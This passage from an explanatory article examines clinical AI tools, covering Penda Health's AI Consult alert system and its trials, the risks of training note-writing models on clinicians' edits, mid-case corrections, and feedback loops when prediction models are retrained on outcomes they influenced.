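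Testing then showed that acknowledging a red alert could trigger another one. If an alert about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was still writing her notes, the software treated her click to acknowledge it as leaving the notes field and sent the unfinished notes to the model. The model could then return another red alert, and acknowledging that one started the cycle again. Engineers fixed this so that acknowledging an alert no longer called the model.

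The model may have been right about each set of unfinished notes it received. If Penda had used clinicians' rejections of these alerts as training labels, the model would have learned to accept incomplete notes, and the pop-ups would still have appeared at the wrong time.

### Relaxing the red threshold

AI Consult's thresholds are written instructions, unlike the numerical threshold for a lung cancer score. The prompt defines each colour and gives examples. Penda included examples so that missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, would trigger a red alert, because clinicians need these measurements to choose tests and make a diagnosis.

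In early tests, the model also gave too many red alerts for incomplete patient histories. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the missing details were reasonable to ask for. But acting on every alert would have required too large a change in how Penda's clinicians record histories, and people who see too many alerts begin to ignore them. Penda therefore made the threshold more lenient.

A less sensitive alert can prevent more harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10 of 100 visits involve a serious mistake. A strict prompt raises red alerts in 60 visits, including all 10 with mistakes, but tired clinicians act on only 30% of the alerts and correct three of the mistakes. A lenient prompt raises red alerts in 20 visits, including only eight of the 10 with mistakes, but clinicians act on 75% of the alerts and correct six of the mistakes. The right threshold depends on both the model's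 accuracy and how clinicians respond.

Penda also added the other two colours. The first design had only red pop-ups, so it could not flag moderate problems without interrupting clinicians. It also had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

More faults appeared during a trial month that began on 30 January 2025, when half of the clinicians started to see the alerts. The model asked for tests that the clinics didn't have. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), it also raised alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. Clinicians reported such problems in surveys and online meetings, and Penda revised the prompt.

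Penda's staff found another problem by watching clinicians work. So many were using the system at once that answers often arrived too late to be useful. Engineers rewrote the code and cut the average wait to under three seconds.

An edit to the prompt that fixes one alert may change thousands of others. Korom and colleagues describe extensive testing but don't report how successive prompts performed on the same set of cases. Penda could generate the answers for such a comparison cheaply, since the model's answers to the 1,469 consultations in the panel's review cost $7.81 in total, but paying doctors to judge the new answers would cost far more.

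Penda would also need to repeat the test whenever OpenAI updated the model, because the same prompt may trigger different alerts with a different release. The early 2025 version of AI Consult used an August 2024 release of GPT-4o, and a later trial used a May 2025 release.

### When Penda decided the clinicians were wrong

Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the model's last response in at least one category was still red. The model ran in silent mode for clinicians who didn't see the alerts, so Penda could calculate the rate for their visits too. In the first month, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were having little effect.

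Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, so they set out to change the clinicians' behaviour rather than the red threshold. Experienced colleagues coached the clinicians, and each clinician received her own left-in-red rate and her ranking among her peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

A lower alert rate doesn't necessarily mean better care, because a clinician can sometimes clear an alert by adding the words the model checks for. The model can also flag a correct decision, which raises the clinician's alert rate. One clinician complained that the model flagged injections in red even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

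### Fewer errors in the notes

To find out whether care had improved, Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who saw the alerts with 49 who didn't. The published total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the tables add up to 39,579, probably because someone swapped two digits. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know that the study involved AI, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

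From March to mid-April 2025, clinicians who saw the alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (in about 29% of visits rather than 35%) and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reduction in the first month had been only 6%, which could easily be chance. Revised prompts, faster answers and coaching were all introduced at about the same time, so the study can't separate their effects.

The doctors judged only what clinicians had written, and clinicians with AI wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in the record-keeping. The doctors also often disagreed, with a kappa of only 0.23 on whether there was a diagnostic error. OpenAI funded the study, selected the doctors and employed several of the paper's authors. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without. When Penda phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't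 feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

Two deaths during the study show how good advice can fail to help, and retraining the model would not have helped either patient. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the comparison group, where the model's red alerts appeared only in the log. An infant with low oxygen died in the AI group during the first month, when red alerts weren't reliably visible. The model had recommended giving oxygen. Penda judged that both deaths might have been preventable if the clinicians had seen and followed the advice.

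### A trial whose raw and adjusted results disagree

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the second version of AI Consult. The trial assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Six Kenyan family physicians decided whether each reported problem counted as a treatment failure. The problems included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back within 14 days, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses.

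Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). Before adjustment, the odds of failure were therefore about 1.08 times as high with AI as without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, this odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The two figures can point in different directions because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. Suppose there are only two clinics, and patients at clinic X are generally sicker:

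| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic Y | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

AI users have fewer failures at each clinic, with an odds ratio of about 0.75, but more failures overall because most of their patients go to clinic X. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

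The trial's adjusted analysis allows for such differences with a model of this form:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = α + βT + u + v

Here p is a patient's chance of treatment failure, and T is 1 for patients in the AI group and 0 for the others. The terms u and v let risk vary by clinic and by clinical officer. The adjusted odds ratio, e^β, compares the two groups after allowing for those differences.

The split between AI and control patients varied widely between clinics. Zimmerman had 1,088 AI patients and 401 controls, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at Zimmerman than at Pipeline, AI would look worse in the raw figure. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because Agweyu and colleagues don't report failures by clinic. Differences between individual officers may also have contributed. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than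 it appears, because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it is compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher odds of failure. The team had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it was too small to detect a modest benefit. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) quotes a co-author's estimate that a trial would need about 139,000 people to do that. The same report describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is the decrease in adjusted odds. In the raw counts, the AI group had eight more failures than the control group.

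In the experts' ratings of 2,000 visits, notes by officers with AI were more likely to contain an appropriate diagnosis (adjusted odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71). The trial thus supports the earlier finding of better notes, but does not establish whether patients recovered any better.

### Were the overrides right?

The trial's physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 cases (4.2%), and judged the clinical officer's response unjustified in 716 (71.6%). It would be wrong to conclude that 71.6% of overrides were mistakes, because the 1,000 responses include advice that officers followed fully or in part. The counts in the trial's flow diagram give this breakdown:

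| Officer's response to the advice | Alerts | Response unjustified | Advice unsafe to some degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 15 (8%) | 9 (5%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 487 (85%) | 16 (3%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 214 (92%) | 17 (7%) |

Most of the unjustified responses came from officers who had followed some of the advice. When officers rejected all of it, the physicians thought the officers were wrong even more often, in 92% of cases.

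An override was still weak evidence that advice was unsafe, since advice that officers rejected outright was about twice as likely to be unsafe as advice they followed at least partly (7.3% against 3.3%). But if Penda had rewritten the prompt to suppress everything officers rejected, it would have removed 17 unsafe pieces of advice along with 206 that the physicians considered mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. It would also have missed the other 25 unsafe pieces, which officers had followed fully or partly.

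The physicians may have judged the officers too harshly. They had to read the model's advice to judge the response, so they may have deferred to it. They also relied on written notes, which might not mention that a patient had refused a test or couldn't afford a drug. In the earlier study, doctors who never saw the model's advice found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the last alert about the diagnosis was red, and a treatment error in 68% of visits where the last alert about treatment was red. These figures measure something different, but they suggest that ignoring a red alert was a mistake in fewer than 92% of cases.

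Advice can also be safe but not worth following. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong. She may therefore be right to ignore a recommendation that contains no medical error. Many of the faults that Penda fixed were of this kind, such as requests for children's blood pressure readings. Overrides can reveal alerts that are badly timed or unsuited to the clinic if someone finds out why clinicians rejected them.

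They can't reveal problems the model failed to flag. In the earlier study, the doctors found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the model's last response on the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of those where its last response on treatment was green. Clinicians had no alert to override in these cases. Incident reports exposed a few such failures, including one where the model didn't object to a drug unsafe in early pregnancy. To find the rest, Penda would have to review a random sample of visits that ended with a green tick.

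All of these studies used GPT-4o, and much stronger models now exist. A newer model would probably give unsafe advice less often, so an even smaller share of clinicians' overrides would point to a medical error.

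## What language models learn from clinicians' edits and corrections

Penda's staff corrected AI Consult by rewriting its prompt. A developer who can change a language model's parameters can also train the model on text that clinicians have corrected. Note-writing tools produce a lot of this text. An ambient scribe records a visit and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then edits and signs, so each visit can leave both a draft and a corrected version.

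These pairs look like ideal training data, but many of the edits have little to do with the model's mistakes.

### What clinicians change, and why

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 200 edited notes from 33 specialties at the University of California, Irvine, and found 713 edited passages. Of these, 40.0% involved tests and procedures, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medicines and 25.9% diagnoses (a passage could count more than once). In a typical example, the draft gave a dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump" and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. Changes of wording and style were much rarer; for instance, swaps between everyday and medical terms appeared in 7.2% of passages.

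Most edits concern medical facts, but clinicians don't make them only to fix errors. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 users of one AI scribe about why they edit its drafts. Some edits did fix plain mistakes, such as a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. Other edits served insurance, billing or legal purposes. A neurosurgeon made sure that notes recorded how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because insurers want to see that before they approve an operation. An oncologist added more detail for billing than clinicians would naturally say aloud to a patient. Another clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling lupus out, as legal protection in case it was diagnosed later. The interviewees were mostly heavy users of the tool, so their reasons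 may not be typical.

Clinicians' edits can also differ in whether they add or remove hedging. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 drafted sections with their final versions. Where clinicians had replaced some of the text, they added hedging words such as "likely" to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all the hedging from 3,135. Zhou and colleagues conclude that edits tend to make notes less certain, but the replacement text was also longer, and by their own averages hedging words rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0 per 100 words. Their list of hedging words also includes "or" and "if".

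The right amount of hedging depends on how sure the clinician was about that patient. If she never said during the visit how sure she was, a model can't learn it from the recording.

### How a real test result can teach a model to invent one

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she has been tired for months, and the doctor says she will check the blood results. The scribe drafts "Fatigue. Review blood results." After the visit, the doctor opens the laboratory system and sees a haemoglobin of 9.4 g/dL, which is low. She changes the note to "Fatigue due to anaemia, haemoglobin 9.4 g/dL. Start iron."

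The edit is correct and the patient's record needs it. But the scribe's only input was the recording, and nobody mentions 9.4 in it.

In ordinary fine-tuning, the training program shows the model an input x and a target text y, and penalises it by the amount

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word of the target, given the input and the words before it. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) To reduce the penalty on this note, the model has to make "9.4" more probable after "haemoglobin", although nothing in the recording favours 9.4 over 10.2 or 13.5. Over thousands of such notes, it can learn only that notes about tired patients often contain a low haemoglobin.

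If doctors add a low blood test result to 60 of every 100 notes about tired patients, a model that always chooses the most probable wording could add one to all 100, including notes about patients who never had the test. A made-up result such as 9.4 is harder to catch than a missing one because it looks like a real measurement.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contain at least one edit that the model's input doesn't support. An AI tagger flagged 57% of notes from 30,000 real visits in the United States, based on their "assessment and plan" sections. One of the team checked 20 visits by hand and judged 80% of the flags correct, which gives the estimate of 45.6% (0.57 × 0.80). Because that check was so small, anything from about 33% to 52% is plausible. The tagger may also have missed some notes, which would raise the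 figure. All six researchers worked or interned at Abridge, the company whose scribe the 30 interviewed clinicians used.

In earlier research, Yao and colleagues (2023) lined up drafts with clinicians' edited versions, token by token, to improve a model's summaries of patient visits. Jeong and colleagues point out that this method assumes every edit is a suitable training target.

### Three ways to classify an edit

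Jeong and colleagues break each pair of texts into "atomic" edits, the smallest changes made for a single reason. They then ask three questions about each edit.

Clinical edits change a draft's medical content by correcting a fact, adding something the draft left out, cutting something inessential, making a statement more specific or changing how certain it sounds. Non-clinical edits affect only layout, grammar or wording.

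A clinical edit is grounded if the model could have made it from the information it was given, and ungrounded if it relies on something else, such as a laboratory system, a conversation in the corridor or the clinician's own judgement.

Jeong and colleagues call an edit "global" if most clinicians would make it and "personal" if it reflects one clinician's habits.

These invented edits show how the answers combine:

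| Edit | Clinical? | Grounded? | General or personal? | Suitable for training a shared model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes "left knee" to "right knee", as the patient said | Yes | Yes | General | Yes |
| Adds a haemoglobin result from the laboratory system | Yes | No | General | No |
| Cuts a normal finding that the patient mentioned | Yes | Yes | Personal | Probably not |
| Turns a paragraph into bullet points | No | Does not apply | Personal | Probably not |

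An edit based on information the model never received can still be useful feedback. If doctors keep adding blood results, the developer should consider connecting the scribe to the laboratory system, so that the model could learn from those edits to include the results. Similarly, if the Beijing oncologists corrected an outline using an MRI scan that the model never received, the developer would have to choose whether to give the model such scans.

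### Simulated edits and a filter

Hospitals and vendors don't publish clinicians' edits, so Jeong and colleagues made a semi-synthetic dataset, in which the medical facts come from real clinicians but the editing is simulated. It uses MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. The task is to write the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the patient's stay. The process has five steps:

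1. A small open model drafts the text from the patient's earlier notes.
2. GPT-5.5 edits the draft to match the facts in the summary that a clinician wrote at the time, then rewrites it in that clinician's style.
3. GPT-5.5 compares the draft with the edited version, separates the changes into atomic edits and classifies each one, with the earlier notes as evidence.
4. A filter undoes the unsuitable edits. It removes additions, restores deletions and puts the original wording back where the editor had replaced it.
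5. The small model trains on the result.

The filtered text is meant only for training. If the earlier notes list warfarin and a clinician deletes it from the draft because the patient has just told her he stopped taking it, the filter will put it back. Listing warfarin would be a dangerous error in the patient's record, but it is the best answer a model could give from the earlier notes. A hospital that used this method would have to keep its training copies separate from the signed notes.

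The team ran the process with three models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). It trained each on the full set of edits, on a set without the ungrounded edits, and on a set without the ungrounded or personal edits.

### More complete summaries, more invented facts

Training on all the edits brought every model's summaries closer to what clinicians had written. MEDCON, which scores the overlap in medical terms from 0 to 1, rose from 0.229 to 0.359 for Gemma, from 0.253 to 0.380 for Qwen and from 0.290 to 0.363 for Llama. The team had removed unsupported details from the clinicians' summaries before this comparison, so guessing them could not raise a model's score.

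At the same time, all three models became less faithful to the notes. On a five-point scale of accuracy, Gemma fell from 2.32 to 2.14, Qwen from 3.39 to 1.94 and Llama from 2.92 to 1.95.

Extra runs with Qwen show how the ungrounded edits contributed:

| Edits used to train Qwen | Overlap with clinicians' terms | Statements that the notes support | Accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.253 | 90.0% | 3.39 |
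| All edits | 0.380 | 75.3% | 1.94 |
| Half of the ungrounded edits removed | 0.372 | 81.1% | 2.40 |
| All ungrounded edits removed | 0.371 | 88.0% | 3.32 |

The filter kept about 93% of the gain in overlap and undid about 86% of the loss in support. Everything else in training stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the ungrounded edits caused most of the loss and little of the gain.

The percentages somewhat understate the filtered model's errors, however, because its summaries averaged 220 words, about twice the original model's 109. If the number of statements grows in proportion to the number of words, 12% of the longer summary is about 2.4 times as many unsupported statements as 10% of the shorter one. For the model trained on all the edits, whose summaries averaged 280 words, the ratio to the original model is about 6.3. A clinician checking a filtered model's summary would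 have more unsupported statements to find than in one of the original model's, though it would also contain many more supported ones.

Eight nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten admissions, with three judging each pair. They found the original model better grounded than the one trained on all the edits in eight of the ten admissions. After training without ungrounded edits, the new model was better in three, equal in six and worse in one. When the team also removed personal edits, the model was better in five, equal in one and worse in four. Ten admissions is a very small sample, and a fair coin would land heads at least eight times in ten about 5% of the time. The result is convincing mainly because the automatic measures agree with it for all three models.

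### How reliable is the filter?

The filter depends on the tagger's labels, which the team compared with those of human experts:

| Question | Tagger agrees with experts | Experts agree unanimously |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical? | 75% (18 of 24 edits) | 84% |
| Grounded or ungrounded? | 78% (117 of 150, for Gemma's drafts) | 63% |
| General or personal? | 52% (13 of 25) | 64% |

The 52% is about what guessing would achieve, because the team chose nearly equal numbers of edits that the tagger called general and personal. The sample also overrepresented rare kinds of edit, such as changes of style that most clinicians would make, so the tagger might do better on an ordinary mix. Even so, developers have little reason to trust this part of the filter yet. It also reduced the gain in overlap for Qwen and Llama, which suggests that some edits labelled personal were useful.

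The groundedness labels are better but far from perfect, and the results depend on which model does the tagging. When the team replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, the two taggers agreed on whether to keep or undo an edit about 82% of the time. The notes supported 88.0% of Qwen's statements with the GPT-5.5 filter, 83.5% with the Claude Opus 4.8 filter, and 75.3% with no filter.

The simulated edits are probably the biggest weakness of the experiment. Nurse practitioners found all 25 of the edits they checked reasonable, but a busy doctor might not make them. GPT-5.5 made about 25 atomic edits to each summary and almost tripled the length of Qwen's drafts, from 107 words to 305, despite instructions to keep the length roughly the same. In Irvine, clinicians edited two or three passages per section. Those units aren't the same, but clinicians seem very unlikely to rewrite drafts so heavily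 every day. Training with fewer edits per draft might produce smaller gains and fewer inventions.

Unlike a real editor, GPT-5.5 also had a finished summary written by a clinician who had never seen the draft, so it could fix errors that a clinician working from the draft would have overlooked. Real edited notes will keep some mistakes from the model's draft, as edited tumour outlines do, and a filter that undoes bad edits won't correct them.

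Finally, MIMIC-III may lack some notes that the original clinicians had. Those notes may have contained some of the facts that look ungrounded, so the dataset could exaggerate the problem. The 30,000 real visits don't have this weakness, and they suggest that ungrounded edits are common enough to worry about.

### Correcting a model partway through a case

Training on corrections is slow. A clinician can also tell the model what is wrong while the patient is still in hospital, and the model can use the correction in its next decision. The correction doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model may make the same mistake with the next patient. A change to Penda's prompt, by contrast, applies to every later visit.

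In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a correction needs to contain. They replayed 300 past cases in stages. Of these, 96 came from a cardiology ward in China, 96 came from an American hospital and 108 were written for teaching. At each stage, a model saw only the results available by then. It had to choose tests and treatments and decide whether the patient should stay in hospital.

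An AI judge looked for each model's first serious error. That could be a clinically unacceptable decision, one that might cause moderate or severe harm, or one that relied on invented or not-yet-available information. The team froze the case at that point and ran the next two stages four times, changing only the feedback:

- no feedback
- a bare rejection, which told the model that its decision had not been accepted and that it should reconsider
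- a structured correction, which gave the problem, the right action and the reason, along with acceptable next steps and any false facts to withdraw
- the same correction written as ordinary prose

Ten annotators with clinical backgrounds, working in groups of three, judged the results for 150 of these errors. They didn't know which feedback the model had received. Senior physicians settled the larger disagreements.

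| Outcome | Bare rejection | Structured correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error gone at the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Original error gone, and the whole decision defensible and free of moderate or severe potential harm | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

With no feedback at all, 24.0% of the errors disappeared by the next stage, so a bare rejection added almost nothing. The prose version worked as well as the structured one (72.6%), so the benefit evidently came from the correction's content rather than its format. A "disagree" click gives a model about as much information as the bare rejection did, which is another reason to ask what is wrong on feedback forms.

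The middle row of the table is a stricter test than the top one, because a model can fix one error and still make a poor decision overall. Chen and colleagues also report an even stricter measure that follows each case through both stages. Of every 100 errors that received a structured correction, about 74 disappeared. In about 40 of those 74 cases, the model's decision was defensible and no new unsafe problem followed. In 21, a new unsafe problem appeared, and in the other 13 the decision was still not defensible.

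### Why new problems followed good corrections

Chen and colleagues suspect that corrections go out of date. Suppose a model plans to send home a patient who is short of breath, and a doctor replies that he may have a clot in his lungs and should start a blood thinner while he waits for a scan. That is good advice until the next day, when the scan shows no clot and the patient's haemoglobin has dropped, which could mean he is bleeding. A model that still treats the correction as an instruction will continue the blood thinner.

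Some evidence supports this explanation, but it can't be the whole one. Claims that the latest results didn't support made up 21% of the new unsafe problems after a structured correction and 13% after a bare rejection. If each affected case had one new problem, unsupported claims would account for about 6.3 cases in 100 after a structured correction (21% of 30.2) and 2.6 after a rejection (13% of 19.7). The difference of 3.7 is only about a third of the 10.5 extra cases.

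Faulty corrections may explain some of the rest. A model drafted them, not a clinician, and the annotators rated only 72% clinically valid and judged that 9% introduced a new risk. Chen and colleagues consider that a small share, but nine in 100 is not much less than the increase they are trying to explain. A model given a correction may also change more of its plan than one told only that its answer was wrong, which would give it more opportunities to make a mistake, but the experiment didn't test this.

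The size of the increase is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 19.1 percentage points, but the 48.8-point advantage in fixing errors is far too large to be due to chance.

Many of the "errors" were also debatable. The physicians' reference standard confirmed only 84 of the 150, so the AI judge's objections were right a little more than half the time. The main results hold for those 84. Structured corrections fixed 54 percentage points more of them than bare rejections did, but new unsafe problems were 11 points more common with structured corrections. When all ten annotators reviewed the same 50 decisions, their agreement on whether there was an error had a kappa of just 0.28. If clinicians disagree this much, some well-explained corrections will lead a model to abandon a reasonable decision.

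The results may not carry over to the strongest current models. For the American and teaching cases, the team tested only open models it could run itself, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The replay also followed the original records, so a corrected model that ordered a test the patient never had got no result. In a hospital, that result might have prevented some of the later mistakes.

### What a useful correction contains

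Training a model on the edited note alone is harmful because it teaches the model to produce the haemoglobin of 9.4 when nothing in the input supports it. The same result is useful if the doctor gives it to the model during the case, because the model can then repeat it without inventing anything. The developer can solve the training problem by saving the result with the recording and training the model on both, so that the edit is grounded and doesn't need to be filtered out.

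For that to work, someone has to record where the new information came from. A complete correction for the tired patient might read: "Haemoglobin was 9.4 g/dL in this morning's blood test, so anaemia is the likely cause of her fatigue. Start iron and look for the source of the blood loss. Reconsider if the repeat test is normal."

This gives the model the fact, the action and the reason, as the successful corrections in Chen and colleagues' experiment did. It also includes the source and time of the result and what would make the advice out of date. Those additions are a sensible response to the two studies, but neither team tested them. Chen and colleagues also didn't test the parts of their correction separately, so giving the right action might have worked nearly as well without the reason.

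Few clinicians will write several sentences explaining every edit. Software could fill in the source and time when a doctor copies a result from another system, and it could ask for a reason only when an edit changes a diagnosis or treatment. For most other edits, the developer will have to use an automatic tagger to label the reason and have experts check a sample of the labels. Changes made for billing or legal protection need particular care, because the reason may not appear in the recording or the final note.

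## Retraining on patient outcomes that the model has changed

A developer can avoid interpreting clinicians' edits by training on what later happened to each patient. But if a model predicts those outcomes, its warnings can also change them. Suppose an early-warning model flags a patient who is about to deteriorate, clinicians treat her, and she recovers. Her record shows an alert with no deterioration after it, just as it would if the alert had been false. Careful error reporting doesn't help, because the record is accurate.

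Models that detect an existing disease mostly don't have this problem, because acting on a flagged chest X-ray doesn't change whether the nodule was cancer on the day of the scan.

### How a good model comes to look worse

Suppose a model monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. It flags 80 of those 100, along with 120 patients who would have stayed well. Clinicians treat everyone it flags and prevent 40 of the 80 from deteriorating.

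| | Without the extra treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorated | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged, stayed well | 120 | 160 |
| Not flagged, deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, stayed well | 780 | 780 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% (40/60) |
| Precision (share of alerts that were right) | 40% | 20% (40/200) |
| Specificity | 87% | 83% |

The model hasn't changed, but its measured precision has halved. In general, if its true sensitivity is s and treatment saves a share e of the patients it correctly flags, its measured sensitivity is:

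s(1 − e)/(1 − se)

Measured precision is the true precision multiplied by (1 − e), where e is the share of correctly flagged patients whom treatment saves. If treatment saved all of them, both measures would be zero, and the hospital might stop using its most useful model.

Of the 800 patients the model didn't flag, 97.5% stayed well in both columns. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows that this figure stays the same whenever the model affects care only through its alerts. A hospital can therefore monitor the uncorrected rate of deterioration among unflagged patients, as long as clinicians don't become less careful when there is no alert.

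### What the next version would learn

For simplicity, suppose that the model cannot distinguish between the 200 flagged patients and correctly puts their risk at 40%, above the hospital's alert threshold of 30%. In the new records only 20% of such patients deteriorated, so a model retrained on those records predicts 20% and raises no alert. Clinicians no longer give the extra treatment, and 40% of these patients deteriorate. The next retraining restores the alert, and the cycle can begin again. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that affect their own outcomes, calls this oscillation.

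A hospital that always flags the 200 highest-scoring patients would avoid this cycle, because their recorded risk of 20% is still far above the 2.5% in the unflagged group. But treatment rarely helps everyone equally. Suppose half of the flagged patients have an infection, and 40 patients in each half would deteriorate without treatment. Antibiotics save 38 of the 40 with an infection, while treatment saves only two of the 40 in the other half. The recorded risk is then 2% for patients with an infection and 38% for the others. A retrained model would rank the patients with an infection below the unflagged group, so it would stop flagging the people its alerts had helped most.

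### Simulating the loop in intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this process in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022; published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023). They took real records of about 130,000 intensive care admissions at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and changed some of the outcomes to those that a working model might have produced. The effective intervention rate, e in the formula above, is the share of correct warnings that lead clinicians to prevent the outcome.

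In the first scenario, a model predicted deaths in intensive care. The team divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained the model on one period, changed outcomes in the next as if clinicians had used the model, and retrained it. After each update, they reset the threshold to keep sensitivity at 90%, so any damage would show up as lower specificity, meaning more false alarms.

At an effective intervention rate of 5%, specificity after one round of retraining was 0.27, compared with 0.44 for a model that had influenced nobody. The AUC was 0.74 instead of 0.82. Specificity varied a lot between periods, so the average over all rounds is a better guide. Average specificity was 0.60 with no influence, 0.48 at a rate of 5% and 0.41 at 50%.

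Surprisingly, the first 5% did more damage than the next 45 percentage points. This may be largely because the simulation also assumed neglect, in which clinicians relax when the model predicts survival, and 1% of the patients it correctly cleared then die. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would die, a model with 90% sensitivity and 50% specificity correctly flags 90 patients and correctly clears 450. Saving 5% of the 90 removes 4.5 deaths from the records, while neglect adds 4.5 deaths among the 450.

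These changes have very different effects on the threshold. Removing 4.5 flagged deaths lowers measured sensitivity from 90% to 89.5%, but adding 4.5 unflagged deaths lowers it to 86%. To get back to 90%, the hospital has to lower the threshold and accept many more false alarms. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining harms a model even with little or no neglect, but their main figures include neglect and so probably exaggerate the damage from successful treatment alone.

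In the second scenario, one model predicted acute kidney injury and a second, trained later, predicted deaths. Acute kidney injury can lead to death, so preventing it also changed who died. At a rate of 5%, the kidney model had altered only 18 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, and the second model's specificity was 0.58 instead of 0.63. At 50%, it had altered 185, and specificity was 0.54. A hospital that uses one model could therefore worsen another that it builds later, and the developer of the later model might not know about the kidney alerts.

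In the third scenario, both models ran at once. When clinicians act on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes and the other model's prediction may be out of date. If clinicians acted on 75% of correct warnings, about 5,800 of the 23,053 kidney predictions and 7,000 of the death predictions became invalid. This problem occurs even without retraining. The remedy is to run every relevant model again after a change in treatment, which costs money and requires new measurements.

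I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the ranges from the published version. Specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining in the first scenario and by 8% to 15% in the second. In the third, each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. These are relative changes, so a drop from 0.44 to 0.27 is a 39% fall.

### When a false alarm comes true

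A wrong prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. Her doctors switch to palliative care, and she dies. The prediction now looks correct in the record, and retraining makes the model more confident that similar patients will die. Adam, Chang and colleagues call this error amplification in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022). Similarly, when an oncologist edits a model's draft of a tumour outline, any of the model's errors that remain can enter the training data.

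Deaths caused by a model's false alarms make the model look more accurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients would die regardless of the model, and it flags 40 of them along with 95 of the other 950. In the worst case, all 95 false alarms lead to deaths. The hospital then records 145 deaths, 135 of which the model had predicted. Measured sensitivity rises from 80% to 93% and precision from 30% to 100%, although the model has caused 95 deaths. If only 5% of the false alarms led to a death, sensitivity would rise to about 82% and precision to 33%, and the five or so extra deaths could easily go unnoticed.

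Adam and colleagues simulated the worst case with Boston intensive care records, updating a model every year to predict death within 48 hours. The model's true AUC fell over successive updates, especially when it started with many false alarms. A threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of survivors gave better results in the long run than the one chosen for the best initial balance of sensitivity and precision, which wrongly flagged 19%. At a 20% false alarm rate, simple models deteriorated much less than a four-layer neural network, which was flexible enough to learn the false labels.

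The simulation shows what could happen rather than what usually does, because no hospital lets a model decide who receives palliative care without a doctor. But a trial in silent mode can't detect error amplification, because clinicians don't see the predictions.

Performance figures after release are therefore hard to interpret, whether they hold steady or fall. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes models that harm patients while still separating high-risk from low-risk patients well, and finds that a decline in that ability can be a sign that the model is helping. To tell whether a model is helping or harming patients, a hospital has to know how the model changed treatment and whether patients did better.

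### A smaller effect in Toronto

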